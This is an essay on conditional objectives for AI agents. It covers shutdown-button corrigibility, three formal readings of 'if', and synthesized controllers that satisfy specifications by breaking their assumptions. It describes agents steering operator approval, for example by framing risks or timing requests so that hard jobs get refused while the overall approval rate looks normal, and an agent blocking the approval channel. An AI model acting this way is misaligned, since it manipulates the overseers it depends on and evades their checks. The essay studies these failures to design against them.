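# Conditional objectives for AI agents, including conditions that depend on what the agent will do

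## What a conditional objective is, and three ways to write one

A conditional objective is an instruction that gives an agent one goal if some condition holds and a different one if it does not. Examples are "run the job if the check passes, otherwise stop" and "book the flight if the client confirms, otherwise release the seat". Every such instruction has a main goal G, a condition C, and a fallback D for when C is false, which is often just to stop. The two cases, C true and C false, are its branches. People give each other such instructions all the time with little trouble. Problems arise when the agent is a system that searches for the highest-scoring course of action, because such a system can often influence whether C is true.

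Decision theory provides the terms for describing that search. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent rarely knows which outcome will occur, so it compares courses of action by expected value, which is the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it may meet, and the world model is the part of the agent that predicts what would follow from a plan. An idealised agent uses its world model to estimate the outcomes of each available policy, then adopts the policy with the highest expected value. Actual AI systems match this description only roughly, but it allows an exact statement of how the ways of writing an objective differ. The procedure treats the condition C like any other part of the outcome, so if a policy makes C more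 likely, that effect is included in the policy's expected value.

The standard case in work on AI alignment is the shutdown button. The agent should work as long as nobody presses the button, and shut down once somebody does. Here C is "nobody presses the button", G is the work and D is shutting down. The designer wants the agent to be corrigible, which means that it accepts correction or shutdown by authorised people without resisting or manipulating them. But an agent that scores higher for working than for shutting down has a reason to keep people away from the button, and one that scores higher for shutting down has a reason to press it or provoke people into pressing it. Both agents are steering the condition, meaning that they act to make it true or false because of how that affects their score.

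### What settles the condition

How much an agent can steer C depends on what determines whether C is true. Sometimes C depends on a past or logical fact, such as whether last night's backup finished or whether a particular number is prime. The agent can find out such a fact but cannot change it, although it can choose how hard to look. Sometimes C depends on an outside event, such as tomorrow's rain or the price of copper. Most agents cannot influence these events, though a trading system with enough money can move prices.

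Many conditions that matter for safety, such as approvals, confirmations and shutdown button presses, depend on a person the agent can influence. The agent writes the summary the operator reads, chooses when to ask, and decides which risks to mention, so it may shift the operator's answer without lying.

Finally, the agent's own later action may determine whether the condition holds, as in "warn the users today if you are going to delete their files tomorrow". The agent has no outside fact to discover, and more than one plan may be self-consistent, meaning best under the goal that applies if the agent carries out that plan.

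The same condition can move between these kinds as an agent's abilities grow. "If the tests pass" describes a fact when a program can only read the test results, but it describes a choice when the program can also edit the tests.

A version of this problem appeared early in research on automated planning. *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* (Boutilier, AAAI symposium, 1993) ranks possible situations by preference and defines "if A, then ideally B" to mean that B holds in the most preferred situations where A holds. This definition handles an instruction like "take the umbrella if it rains, otherwise leave it at home", but it can produce silly goals. An agent that expects rain considers only rainy situations, so "it rains" holds in all the best ones and becomes a goal alongside "have the umbrella".

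Boutilier therefore restricted goals to what the agent controls. A proposition is controllable if the agent can make it true or false in any circumstances, influenceable if the agent can do so in at least some circumstances, and uninfluenceable otherwise. The agent holds fixed only its beliefs about uninfluenceable propositions and looks for the best situations compatible with those beliefs. Its goals are the controllable propositions that are true in all of those situations.

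His example is a robot that can set an office thermostat. The robot finds the thermostat set high, but has reason to think that the owner wants it low and that a caretaker turned it up. If the robot took the present setting as given, it would consider only situations in which the thermostat is high, and would conclude that the thermostat ought to be high. When it holds fixed only the owner's wish, it turns the thermostat down. The robot can still use the old setting as evidence of what the owner wants, but it must not treat that setting as a limit on what to aim for.

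The definition gives the right result in the thermostat case because Boutilier, who calls his own model naive, assumes that the robot's actions have no side effects and that changing the setting doesn't change what the owner wants. If an agent instead fully controls whether its operator approves a job, approval is no longer among the beliefs it holds fixed. If it also ranks an approved and finished job above stopping, the best situations all include approval, so the same definition makes approval one of its goals. Limiting goals to what the agent controls keeps it from trying to make it rain, but doesn't stop it from trying to influence the person whose consent it needs.

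### What someone who intends "G if C" is committed to

Philosophers of action have studied conditional intentions in people, and their distinctions are useful for designing agents even where their conclusions do not carry over. Ferrero's *Conditional Intentions* (2009) takes its examples from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, in which Don Giovanni invites the statue of a man he has killed to dinner. The sentence "If Don Giovanni invites the statue, the statue will dine with him" has two readings. The external reading is that the invitation will lead the statue to form an intention simply to dine. The internal reading is that the statue already has an intention, whose content is "dine if invited".

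The two readings differ even before anyone learns whether C holds. Someone who already intends to do G if C has to be ready in case C comes true, and has to keep other plans compatible with that. Someone who will only come to intend G later doesn't have to do either yet. Ferrero insists that a conditional intention is in full force from the start, and that the arrival of C only makes its demands more specific. For an AI agent, the external reading corresponds to a system that somebody gives the goal G once C holds, and the internal reading to a system that has the whole conditional from the start.

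The two also differ afterwards, if C turns out to be false after all or stops holding. Kirk Ludwig, another philosopher, holds that a conditional intention is a commitment to a contingency plan, made while the condition is still open and the person can find out in time, with reasonable effort, whether it holds. Once the person learns that C holds, a new, unconditional intention replaces the conditional one. Ferrero, in *Ludwig on Conditional Actions*, objects that the intention stays conditional throughout. The person merely comes to take the condition for granted, and if later news casts doubt on it, they go back to the intention they had all along. On Ludwig's account this return is a second change of intention, and Ferrero thinks that only a persisting conditional structure explains why people should return to exactly the condition they had stopped thinking about. Ludwig, in *Reply to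 Ferrero*, maintains that the reasons for an intention are not part of its content.

The difference may matter little for people. Ludwig does not say that the later intention is to act no matter what, and on either account a sensible person stops when the reason for acting disappears. A designer cannot count on a machine to have the same good sense. If approval triggers a plain goal G, approval is no longer part of the agent's objective, and an operator who withdraws it an hour later is just an obstacle to G. Whichever account is right about human minds, Ferrero's form is safer to build because it keeps C in the objective for as long as the action lasts.

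A genuine condition on an intention is one that the person already regards as a reason for acting. For example, someone who dislikes loud music may intend to leave a party early if the music is too loud. Not every "if" expresses such a condition. Davidson (1978) argues in *Intending* that the "if" clauses in "I'll do it if I can" and "I'll do it if I don't change my mind" add nothing to the plain statement of intention. Being unable to leave the party early, for instance, is no reason for or against leaving early.

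Ferrero accepts Davidson's distinction but gives the "if I can" clauses a larger role. He calls them preconditions and contrasts them with restrictive conditions, which limit the circumstances in which the person intends to act. For example, Donna Elvira, whom Don Giovanni has deserted, threatens to tear his heart out if she finds him and he does not return to her. Finding him is a precondition, and his failure to return is a restrictive condition.

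This matters for steering because the two kinds of condition differ in what someone can coherently do to affect them. Elvira cannot coherently intend to kill Don Giovanni while going into seclusion so as never to meet him. With a restrictive condition, someone can coherently try to keep the condition from being met. Masetto, a peasant in the opera, intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée Zerlina, but may quite reasonably do all he can to prevent the attempt. Ferrero even allows that Don Giovanni could sincerely offer to marry Zerlina if she accepts by next week while doing his best to keep her from accepting in time. Ferrero grants that this case is bizarre, but holds that it breaks none of the norms of intending.

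So the human notion of a conditional intention doesn't include an instruction to leave the condition alone, and a designer who wants that restraint has to add it. An agent can also easily mistake a restrictive condition for a precondition. If it treats approval as one more thing the job requires, like electricity or disk space, then getting the approval looks like an ordinary step in the job.

An objective with a fallback can be described as a pair of conditional intentions, to do G if C and to do D if not C. Ferrero points out that such a pair is coherent only if preparing for one half does not spoil the other before the person learns which half applies. Donna Anna intends to go to a party if Don Ottavio goes and to stay away if he doesn't. If he is to pick her up on the way, she can wait to find out whether he is going. If he is travelling separately and may arrive after her, at some point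 she has to give up one of the two intentions without knowing whether he will go.

### Three readings of the same instruction

The instruction "do G if C, otherwise D" does not specify what quantity an agent should maximise, and there are at least three natural candidates. Below, π stands for a policy, and a subscript π on a probability P or an expected value E means that the agent computes it assuming it follows π.

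The implication reading borrows the "if" of elementary logic. The objective counts as met whenever C is false or the agent achieves G, and the agent maximises the probability of meeting it:

$$P_\pi(\text{not } C \text{ or } G \text{ achieved}) = 1 - P_\pi(C)\,\bigl(1 - P_\pi(G \text{ achieved} \mid C)\bigr)$$

Branching utility scores each outcome by G where C is true and by D where C is false, and the agent maximises the average over both:

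$$P_\pi(C)\,E_\pi[G \mid C] + \bigl(1 - P_\pi(C)\bigr)\,E_\pi[D \mid \text{not } C]$$

Conditional value is the expected value of G calculated only over the cases in which C is true:

$$E_\pi[G \mid C]$$

Here G and D do double duty as names for the goals and for the values the agent assigns to outcomes under them.

A small example shows how much these differ. An agent should run a job if its operator approves and stop otherwise. The operator approves half the time if the agent doesn't try to influence the decision. With some effort, the agent can raise the probability of approval to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1, and either change subtracts 1 from the value it obtains. Stopping is worth 4. Running an approved job is worth 10 on average, which already accounts for the job succeeding 80% of the time.

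Under branching utility, leaving approval alone gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Pushing it up gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 8.4, and pushing it down gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 3.6. Under the implication reading, the agent fails to meet the objective only if the operator approves and the job then fails, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if the agent leaves approval alone. The score is a probability, so the penalty for effort doesn't naturally fit into it, and the table leaves it out. Under conditional value, an approved job is worth 10 however likely approval is, and pushing approval up or down only subtracts 1.

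| Reading | Leave approval at 0.5 | Push it up to 0.9 | Push it down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching utility | 7 | **8.4** | 3.6 |
| Implication reading | 0.90 | 0.82 | **0.98** |
| Conditional value | **10** | 9 | 9 |

Values can be compared only within a row, because the rows use different scales. A different option has the highest value under each reading. The first agent lobbies for approval, the second tries to get turned down, and the third leaves the operator alone. All three follow the instruction under some interpretation of "if".

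The agent with branching utility lobbies because the two branches differ in value by 6. Raising the probability of the better branch by 0.4 therefore gains it 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, which exceeds the penalty for the effort. If the gap were less than 2.5, it would not lobby, and if stopping had a value of 16, it would lobby just as hard for a refusal. Unlike the other two formulas, this one gives the agent a reason to do D properly when the operator says no. But the designer has to value the job and the stop on a single scale, and any remaining difference gives the agent a motive to steer the operator's answer.

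Under the implication reading, the agent gains from a refusal because refusal removes the chance of failure, so its incentive to cause one depends on how likely it is to fail at the job. An agent that always succeeded would score 1 whatever the operator did, while one that always failed could raise its score from 0.5 to 0.9 by lowering the probability of approval from 0.5 to 0.1. Adding the fallback as a second implication ("and if the operator refuses, stop") changes none of the figures in the table, provided that the agent always manages to stop. Engineers know the same behaviour from controllers derived automatically from logical specifications, which can falsify the assumptions in those specifications.

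Ferrero argues mainly against this same reading. In his example, a nurse intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if the patient is still alive. If the "if" works as it does in elementary logic, the nurse can carry out the intention by killing the patient. Ferrero concedes that the example does not settle the question, because a defender of the reading can say that the nurse's other duties rule out the killing and that the conditional itself is fine. His stronger objection is that carrying out an intention is an achievement, and only changing the dressing would count as one. When C can no longer come true, the person has neither succeeded nor failed. The intention is moot, and the only guidance it still gives is to decide again what to do now.

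The defender's reply is even weaker for machines than for nurses, because a nurse has a conscience and a professional code, while an agent whose whole objective is the first formula has no other duties.

### Choosing which cases count

Conditional value looks like the numerical version of Ferrero's mootness, because it leaves cases where C is false out of the average. In the approval case, this produces the behaviour a designer would want.

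However, the formula is undefined if C has no chance of being true, and it doesn't cover D, so the refused cases need a separate instruction. It also gives the agent no reason to keep approval possible. As long as an approved job is still worth 10, a policy under which the operator's messages nearly always get lost scores the same as one under which they arrive.

The more serious weakness appears when jobs differ in value. Suppose the job is worth 18 in easy cases and 2 in hard ones, and both are equally likely, so the average is still 10. If operators approve both equally often, the conditional value is also 10. But suppose the agent can tell easy cases from hard ones before it asks, and gets the operator to refuse every hard one, perhaps by dwelling on the risks or by sending the request after office hours. Every approved case is then an easy one, and the score rises from 10 to 18. Even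 if this effort subtracts one unit, as before, it doesn't lower the score, because the agent makes the effort only in cases that are refused and therefore left out of the average.

The agent can do this without perfect influence. With the powers from the first example, it can raise the approval rate to 0.9 in easy cases and lower it to 0.1 in hard ones. Nine in ten approved jobs are then easy, and the score is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 2 − 1 = 15.4. The overall approval rate is still one half, as it was before the agent interfered, so an operator who monitors only that rate sees nothing unusual.

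The agent's behaviour does not depend on the value of stopping. With these numbers the operator might not mind refusing hard jobs, since a hard job is worth 2 and stopping is worth 4. If hard jobs were worth 12, the operator would lose 8 on each refusal, but the agent would still have an incentive to get them refused, because without them its average would rise from 15 to 18.

The conditional value of a policy exceeds some number v exactly when the average of (G − v), counting cases where C is false as zero, is above zero. Let v* be the highest conditional value the agent can reach. An agent aiming at v* gains from making C true wherever G would be above v* and from making C false wherever G would be below it. It therefore acts like an agent with branching utility whose fallback is worth v*. In the first example, the agent had nothing to gain from changing the probability of C only because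 every approved job was worth v* on average.

The agent's best choice in one case therefore depends on what it could have earned in others. On a hard job, it scores better if it is refused, because easy jobs earn 18. If easy jobs earned nothing, it would score better on the same hard job if it were approved. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) establishes this dependence for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves from state to state by actions with partly random results. In the paper, the agent collects rewards on its way to a goal state, and its score is the average reward over the runs that reach the goal. In the paper's example, the best choice in one state changes when a reward elsewhere rises from 0 to 1, even though the agent can no longer reach that reward from that state.

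This cannot happen with ordinary expected value, because rewards the agent cannot reach from its current state don't affect which action is best there. An ordinary planner can therefore work backwards from the end, choosing the action in each state based only on what can happen afterwards. A planner for conditional value has to consider the whole policy. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* gives a general method for finding the best policy, but it takes exponential time in the worst case, meaning that each addition to the model multiplies the work.

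## Meeting a conditional goal by making its condition false

Some of the clearest cases of machines avoiding a task by making its condition false come from reactive synthesis, a field of computer science in which a tool automatically builds a controller from a logical specification. The controller, which might run a robot or part of a chip, must keep responding indefinitely to its environment, including any people and other machines it deals with. The specification consists of guarantees, which the controller must meet, and assumptions about how the environment will behave. The tool looks for a controller that meets the guarantees in every run in which the environment meets the assumptions. If none exists, the tool reports that the specification is unrealizable.

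Few useful guarantees are possible without assumptions. No robot can be guaranteed to get through a doorway if somebody may stand in it for ever. So the specification takes the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", and standard tools use the implication reading of this "if". The assumptions are the condition C, the guarantees are the main goal G, and there is usually no fallback D. The tool treats its search as a game that the controller wins if the guarantees hold or the assumptions fail. A controller can therefore win by making the assumptions fail. This is called vacuous satisfaction, meaning that the "if" statement is true only because its first half is false.

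### A promise with a way out

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the fault with a coach who promises the team's owners a win, on the reasonable assumption that no player gets injured during the match. The coach can avoid breaking the promise either by working hard to win or by injuring one of the players in the last few minutes.

They write the implication reading as a table of payoffs, alongside other tables that express different preferences. The table below applies three of these to the coach example. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters.

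| Outcome | Plain implication | Winning preferred | Cooperation preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, no injury | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Win, player injured | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Loss, player injured | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss, no injury | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the plain implication, the coach has no reason to prefer winning to injuring a player, and injuring a player is usually easier. The middle column gives him a reason to win whenever he can, but if he is certain to lose, injuring a player still raises his payoff from 0 to 1. Only the last column removes that gain. Even there, an injury that somehow turned a loss into a win would raise his payoff from 0.25 to 0.75, so the column discourages breaking the assumption but doesn't rule it out.

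Bloem and colleagues also give a small formal example, in which a system receives requests from its environment and issues grants. The specification assumes that the environment keeps making requests for ever, and that after each request it waits for a grant before making another. If these assumptions hold, the system must grant every request at the next step. A system that never grants anything still meets this specification, because it forces one of the assumptions to fail. After the first request, the environment either makes another, which breaks the assumption about waiting, or makes no more, which breaks the assumption that requests keep coming.

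One partial remedy depends on the distinction between safety and liveness requirements. A safety requirement is that something never happens, so any breach occurs at a definite moment. A liveness requirement is that something happens eventually or repeatedly, so no finite record can prove a breach, because the event may still come. Many practical tools accept only a restricted class of specifications called GR(1), for which the search is fast. These tools commonly apply a stricter rule that requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the silent system above, which breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, before the environment has broken any assumption.

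But the stricter rule fails if the guarantee is instead that the system grants every request *eventually*. A system can then withhold grants forever without breaking the guarantee at any particular moment, so the rule doesn't exclude it.

### A maze and a forklift

Existing tools produce such controllers regularly. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows this with a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so robots can change rows only in the middle column. One robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners again and again. The specification treats a second robot in the maze as the environment, and its assumption is that this robot visits the lower left and upper right corners again and again. Each robot can move one cell at a time, and neither can enter a cell the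 other occupies.

The assumption is needed because the second robot could otherwise park in the middle column for ever, and no strategy could then get the first robot across. It guarantees that the middle will become free sooner or later. A sensible strategy for the first robot is to wait in the lower right corner until the second robot has gone up, move into the lower middle cell, wait again until the second robot reaches its upper right corner, and then go up and across to the upper left. The return trip works similarly, and both robots keep visiting their corners for ever.

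The synthesis tool slugs produced a shorter strategy. The first robot waits until the second has moved to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there. The second robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption fails and the specification holds. If the second robot doesn't set off at once, the first parks in the middle passage instead. Neither robot completes its rounds in either case.

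This happens because of how the tool searches. The standard algorithm works backwards from winning positions and gives every position a rank, and the finished strategy chooses moves to lower that rank. In a worked example, Majumdar and colleagues show that two positions can have the same rank even though the controller can force its own goal from one and can only block the environment's goal from the other. A strategy that follows these ranks therefore cannot distinguish progress toward the controller's goal from blocking the environment's.

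*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) reports this fault in a physical robot. The forklift had to keep delivering cargo between stations. An early version of the specification assumed that the station sensor does not change while the forklift stands still, and that if the forklift drives forward, it eventually leaves the station. The controller drove forward at a station and, if the sensor still showed the station one step later, stopped permanently. Under the first assumption, the sensor reading then stayed the same, so the forklift never left the station. This made the second assumption false, so the controller no longer had to deliver anything.

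Maoz and Ringert found the cause because their tool could label each step of the controller with its purpose, such as preventing the environment from meeting an assumption. This early controller had only 80 states, so they could trace the behaviour to its source and rewrite the assumption. Towards the end of the project, the controllers became too large to inspect by hand. The final ones for the two forklift variants had 3,412 and 2,888 states.

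The forklift also showed what happens under the implication reading when an assumption fails by accident. Once, the sensor reported a station that wasn't there. The forklift stopped to drop its cargo, but the next reading showed no station, which broke the assumption about standing still. The forklift then went into an endless loop of stopping. Another assumption was that the forklift would meet at most two low obstacles between stations. When a flickering distance sensor broke this assumption, the forklift kept driving forward without stopping at obstacles, although "do not run into obstacles" was the first requirement on the designers' list.

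In these two incidents, the specification contained no instruction for the case where C is false, so any behaviour was acceptable in that case. Nothing manipulated the condition itself. Bloem and colleagues make the same point with a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, a controller that does only what the specification requires may stop serving all of them.

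### The same fault in conditional intentions

Khan and Lespérance (2006), in *On the Semantics of Conditional Commitment*, consider a seller in an online market who is committed to shipping goods if the buyer pays. Some earlier formal logics of agents' beliefs and intentions represent this commitment as an intention that either the buyer never pays, or the buyer pays and the seller ships. A seller with that intention can fulfil it by blocking debits from the buyer's account. Khan and Lespérance call such an agent under-committed.

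Other logics avoid this by using a conjunction, in which the seller intends both that the condition come true and that the action follow. This has the opposite fault, because a seller who will replace defective goods if the buyer returns them now intends that the buyer return something defective, and can arrange this by shipping a faulty item. Khan and Lespérance call this over-commitment, and find it in how a published standard for communication between software agents treats conditional requests. In Ferrero's terms, it is a formal version of mistaking a restrictive condition for a precondition.

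The proposed solution keeps the disjunction and adds a constraint: if the agent intends that the condition stay false forever, it must already know that the condition can never come true. The seller may accept that payment has become impossible, for example because the buyer has gone out of business, but may not aim for non-payment while payment is still possible. Because the rest of the definition is a disjunction, the seller also has no reason to provoke a return.

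Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that, under this constraint, a seller who has promised replacements can no longer intend that buyers never return a defective product, though a good manufacturer intends just that. Ferrero's Masetto would also break the rule, because he tries to prevent the attempt he means to punish. The strictness seems right for a shutdown button or an approval, where the operator should stay free to choose either branch, but wrong for a penalty clause, where everyone would prefer that the occasion for the penalty never arise.

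The constraint also lets an agent intend not to find out whether the condition holds, so the seller could leave the bank statement unopened. Khan and Lespérance say they could easily strengthen the definition to exclude this, but are not sure that doing so is always appropriate.

### Assumptions the environment can keep whatever the agent does

Synthesis researchers have mostly tried to fix this problem by changing the specification or the search. One approach restricts which assumptions are allowed. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) accepts an assumption only if the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the agent does. "If the robot moves from Room 1, it ends up in Room 1 or Room 4" is allowed because the building's layout guarantees it. "The agent will eventually press the lever" is rejected because the agent may decide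 not to.

They also change the agent's objective, requiring it to reach its goal against every environment strategy that keeps the assumption true *no matter what the agent does*. The agent cannot make the assumption false against such an environment, so it can succeed only by reaching the goal.

Designers can still use ordinary tools. Any controller that satisfies the plain implication also satisfies the new definition, because the assumption holds in every environment the definition covers, and the implication then guarantees the goal. A controller can satisfy the new definition without satisfying the implication, but Aminof and colleagues prove that a controller of one kind exists exactly when a controller of the other kind does. The proof uses the fact that one side always has a winning strategy in these games. If no controller can ensure the implication, the environment has a strategy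 that satisfies the assumption and defeats the goal whatever the agent does. The new definition requires the agent to achieve the goal against that strategy, so no controller can meet the definition either.

Checking whether an assumption qualifies is as hard as synthesis. For specifications in linear temporal logic, the usual language for saying that something "always" or "eventually" happens, the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The restriction also excludes assumptions that designers want. The maze assumption fails because the first robot can always park in a corner that the second one needs. The assumption in the request-and-grant example also fails, because the system can always break it by never granting.

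An assumption can pass and still let an agent meet its goal by making the assumption false. Taken by themselves, the two forklift assumptions pass, because both hold whatever the forklift does in an environment where a single forward move always takes it off the station. But a real station may be longer than one move. If the forklift has driven forward and is still on the station, it can break the assumption by stopping. The definition allows this because it doesn't require the controller to succeed in environments with long stations. The restriction protects the agent's designer only if the assumption holds in the actual environment whatever the agent does.

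A stronger requirement is that the controller cannot force the environment to violate its assumptions from any position the two can reach. Klein and Pnueli (2010) call such an environment well-separated and propose a modified synthesis game to check for this property. Maoz and Ringert suggest this work as a possible remedy for the forklift example. The game tests whether the controller could win solely by forcing a violation. If it can, the specification has a loophole, which the designer can close before building anything.

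The usual way to close this loophole is to make the assumption about the environment apply only while the agent cooperates. In the final forklift specification, the assumption that a loaded forklift driving forward will eventually find a station lapses if the forklift stops or reverses. Stopping then no longer breaks the assumption, so the forklift still has to make its deliveries. However, the designer has to find every clause that needs this change, and the repaired assumptions are longer and harder to check by eye. A specification without well-separation may also still have a good solution. In the maze, the robot can block its neighbour, but it also has a strategy under which both complete their rounds. A designer who insists on well-separation has to rewrite the problem before letting the tool look for that strategy.

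### Ranking controllers by how well they cooperate

The other approach keeps the assumptions unchanged and restricts which controllers are acceptable. An early version is assume-guarantee synthesis, a method by Chatterjee and Henzinger that Bloem and colleagues discuss in their survey. It builds two processes at once, each with its own specification. Together they must meet both specifications, which rules out mutual obstruction. Each process must also meet its own specification when the other is replaced by any process that still meets the other specification.

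The second demand makes the result useful to engineers who build components separately, but it can be too strict. Suppose that one process must keep sending signals, never at two steps in a row, and the other must repeat each signal one step later. A process that copies each signal it receives works with any partner. If the copier must also never be silent for two steps in a row, the pair can still succeed when the first process signals at every second step. But the first process may signal less often without breaking its own specification, and then the copier fails. Assume-guarantee synthesis therefore has no solution, even though a working pair exists.

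Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, treat the controller and its environment less symmetrically. They rank controllers by what each controller enforces and what it leaves possible at every moment. Combining these requirements and removing duplicates gives 14 levels of cooperation, and controllers at six of them satisfy the original implication. In their example, an IT provider has a contract under which, if a customer's computer breaks, the provider will eventually deliver a new one, or a technician will fix the old one and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that any blockage on the road eventually clears, and that a technician who can get through eventually succeeds. However, the provider can block the road. All five behaviours below fulfil the contract.

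| What the provider does | Promise to the customer | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road, sends nothing | Fails once the computer breaks | Cannot hold |
| Blocks the road, keeps sending supplies | Holds if the computer recovers by itself | Cannot hold |
| Leaves the road open, sends a technician with supplies | Holds if the assumptions hold | Can still hold |
| Blocks the road, keeps delivering new computers | Always holds | Cannot hold |
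| Leaves the road open, keeps delivering new computers | Always holds | Can still hold |

The provider cannot reach the sixth level, at which the controller enforces both the promise and the assumptions, because it cannot clear every blockage. The best it can do is the last row of the table. The technician on an open road respects the assumptions, but the new computers behind a roadblock serve the customer more reliably, so a designer has to say which matters more to rank them.

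The tool builds a controller at the highest level it can reach from the start, and the controller moves up a level whenever events allow. Building it takes doubly exponential time in the length of the specification in the worst case, as ordinary synthesis from temporal logic does, although the intermediate structures are larger in practice. The weakness is at the bottom of the ranking, where a controller may break the assumption if that is the only way to satisfy the implication. The paper suggests preferring such a controller to one that does not ensure the implication, unless there are good reasons not to. There plainly are such reasons for a shutdown instruction, so a designer would have to put the cooperative levels first.

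### Keeping the condition possible

Majumdar and colleagues turn one of these levels into a firm requirement, and a controller that breaks it does not count as a solution. They require a strategy to be non-conflicting: after any finite stretch of play that the strategy permits, the environment must still have some way to continue that meets its assumptions. Let $L$ be the set of all infinite runs possible under the strategy, $A$ the set of runs that meet the assumptions, and $\text{pfx}$ the operation that collects all the finite beginnings of a set of runs. The requirement is then

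$$\text{pfx}(L) = \text{pfx}(L \cap A).$$

At every point a run can reach, there must still be some way to continue it so that the assumptions hold. The slugs strategy violates this requirement as soon as its robot parks in the lower left corner, because the second robot can then never visit that corner. The patient strategy meets the requirement, because the second robot can always still make its rounds. The ordinary implication also applies, so if the second robot does make its rounds, the first must complete its own.

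This requirement applies to the whole strategy, and nobody can check it by looking at a single run. Suppose that under one strategy the environment can circle through three positions indefinitely, but can leave at any time for a position that meets its assumption. A run that circles forever is acceptable here because the environment could have left. A second strategy closes the exit. The same run is still possible, but it is now unacceptable because the environment has no way to meet its assumption. A test that examines runs one at a time therefore can't distinguish the two strategies.

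A log in which an operator never approves a job also looks the same whether the operator preferred to say no or the agent had set up the system so that no approval could arrive. The two cases differ in what would have happened if the operator had tried to approve.

Guarantees are conditions on runs, so for the same reason a designer cannot get non-conflicting strategies by adding another guarantee to the specification. Majumdar and colleagues had to change the search itself. The standard GR(1) algorithm computes its winning positions by three nested loops of repeated refinement. Theirs adds a fourth, which checks that a path to the controller's goal remains open wherever the standard algorithm would only require the controller to keep the environment from its goal. The number of steps in the new algorithm grows at most with the square of the number of positions, multiplied by the number of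 goals on each side. The standard algorithm has the same rate of growth when both work on whole sets of positions at a time. When they handle positions one by one, the new method is slower in theory as well.

In practice it takes longer and produces larger controllers. The table gives results for mazes of different sizes, computed on a 2 GHz processor. Every strategy in the table that came from the standard algorithm blocks the other robot.

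| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Obstruction accounts for much of the difference in size, because a robot that parks in a corner needs very few instructions. Majumdar and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a more agile second robot, which could move two cells at a time and jump over the first, so that the first robot could no longer break the assumptions. In the 3 × 20 maze, the standard algorithm then needed 3,926 states and 37 seconds, compared with 6,000 states and 163 seconds for the new one. In the 63 × 2 maze the gap stayed wide, with 4,938 states and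 2 seconds for the standard algorithm and 15,465 states and 54 seconds for the new one.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes what the environment can do. Majumdar and colleagues point out that their method assumes the environment is as flexible as the rules of the game permit. If the second robot has to recharge in the lower left corner before it can go to the upper right, but the model omits this, the first robot's strategy may cut the second off from its charger, because in the model the second can still reach its next goal. The first robot would then have trapped the second, even though the proof of non-conflictingness is formally correct.

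### What is left without an exact model

All of these algorithms need a complete list of positions and the moves available in each. An agent that works through email, code and conversation has no such list, and even the one for a toy forklift was flawed. Maoz and Ringert assumed that once the forklift turned, its distance sensor would no longer detect an obstacle, but when it turned in a corner of the room, it faced another wall and stopped. The proofs therefore do not apply to an agent without such a list, but some of the ideas do, to varying degrees.

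The easiest remedy to transfer is to specify what the agent must do when C is false. The runaway forklift and the idle flight controller both caused harm because their specifications left that case open, and a designer can fill the gap without knowing how C became false. Bloem and colleagues describe one such design, by Li and colleagues, in which a controller alerts a human operator some steps before a possible failure. A fallback limits what the agent gains by making C false, though it does not stop the agent from choosing the branch it prefers.

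Designers can also restrict the conditions when they draft an objective, by checking whether the agent could make each one false and preferring conditions that rest on records the agent cannot change. The escape clause from the forklift example is useful here too, because an obligation should survive if the agent itself caused the condition to fail. Someone then has to establish what caused the failure, which is simple when a forklift stops and much harder when an agent has written a discouraging summary.

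The condition "the operator approves" shows the limit of the formal test. It passes because an operator could approve everything regardless of what the agent does. But under the definition of Aminof and colleagues, the agent has to succeed only with operators who do approve everything. The definition requires nothing of the agent when the operator reads what the agent writes and might change their mind, even though the condition is supposed to protect that operator.

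A designer can state Khan and Lespérance's constraint without a map of the environment, and could put it into an instruction almost word for word. The constraint is harder to enforce, because it restricts what the agent intends and an observer sees only what the agent does.

Non-conflictingness is still useful as a test. A tester cannot tell from logs whether approval would still work, so the tester has to try it. If the tester can copy the agent's environment, they can stop the agent partway through a task, have the operator approve in the copy, and see whether the approval arrives and the job runs. This checks only a sample of moments, whereas the algorithm checks all of them, but it tests the actual system, including anything the designer forgot to model.

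Even a perfect test for non-conflictingness would miss weaker kinds of steering, because non-conflictingness requires only that the condition can still come true, however unlikely that becomes. An agent that lowers the chance of its operator approving from 0.5 to 0.1 by talking to them would pass, since approval remains possible at every moment. Synthesis tools can mostly ignore this problem because they demand success in every run where the assumptions hold, so making such runs rarer does not help the controller. It does help an agent that maximises a probability or an average, and to remove that benefit a designer has to change what the agent gains when the condition holds and when it fails.

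## Compensating the agent so that it does not steer the condition

Indifference methods remove an agent's motive to steer the condition by adding a compensating amount to its score in one branch, so that both branches are worth the same to it. The amount is just a number the agent uses to compare plans, not an actual payment.

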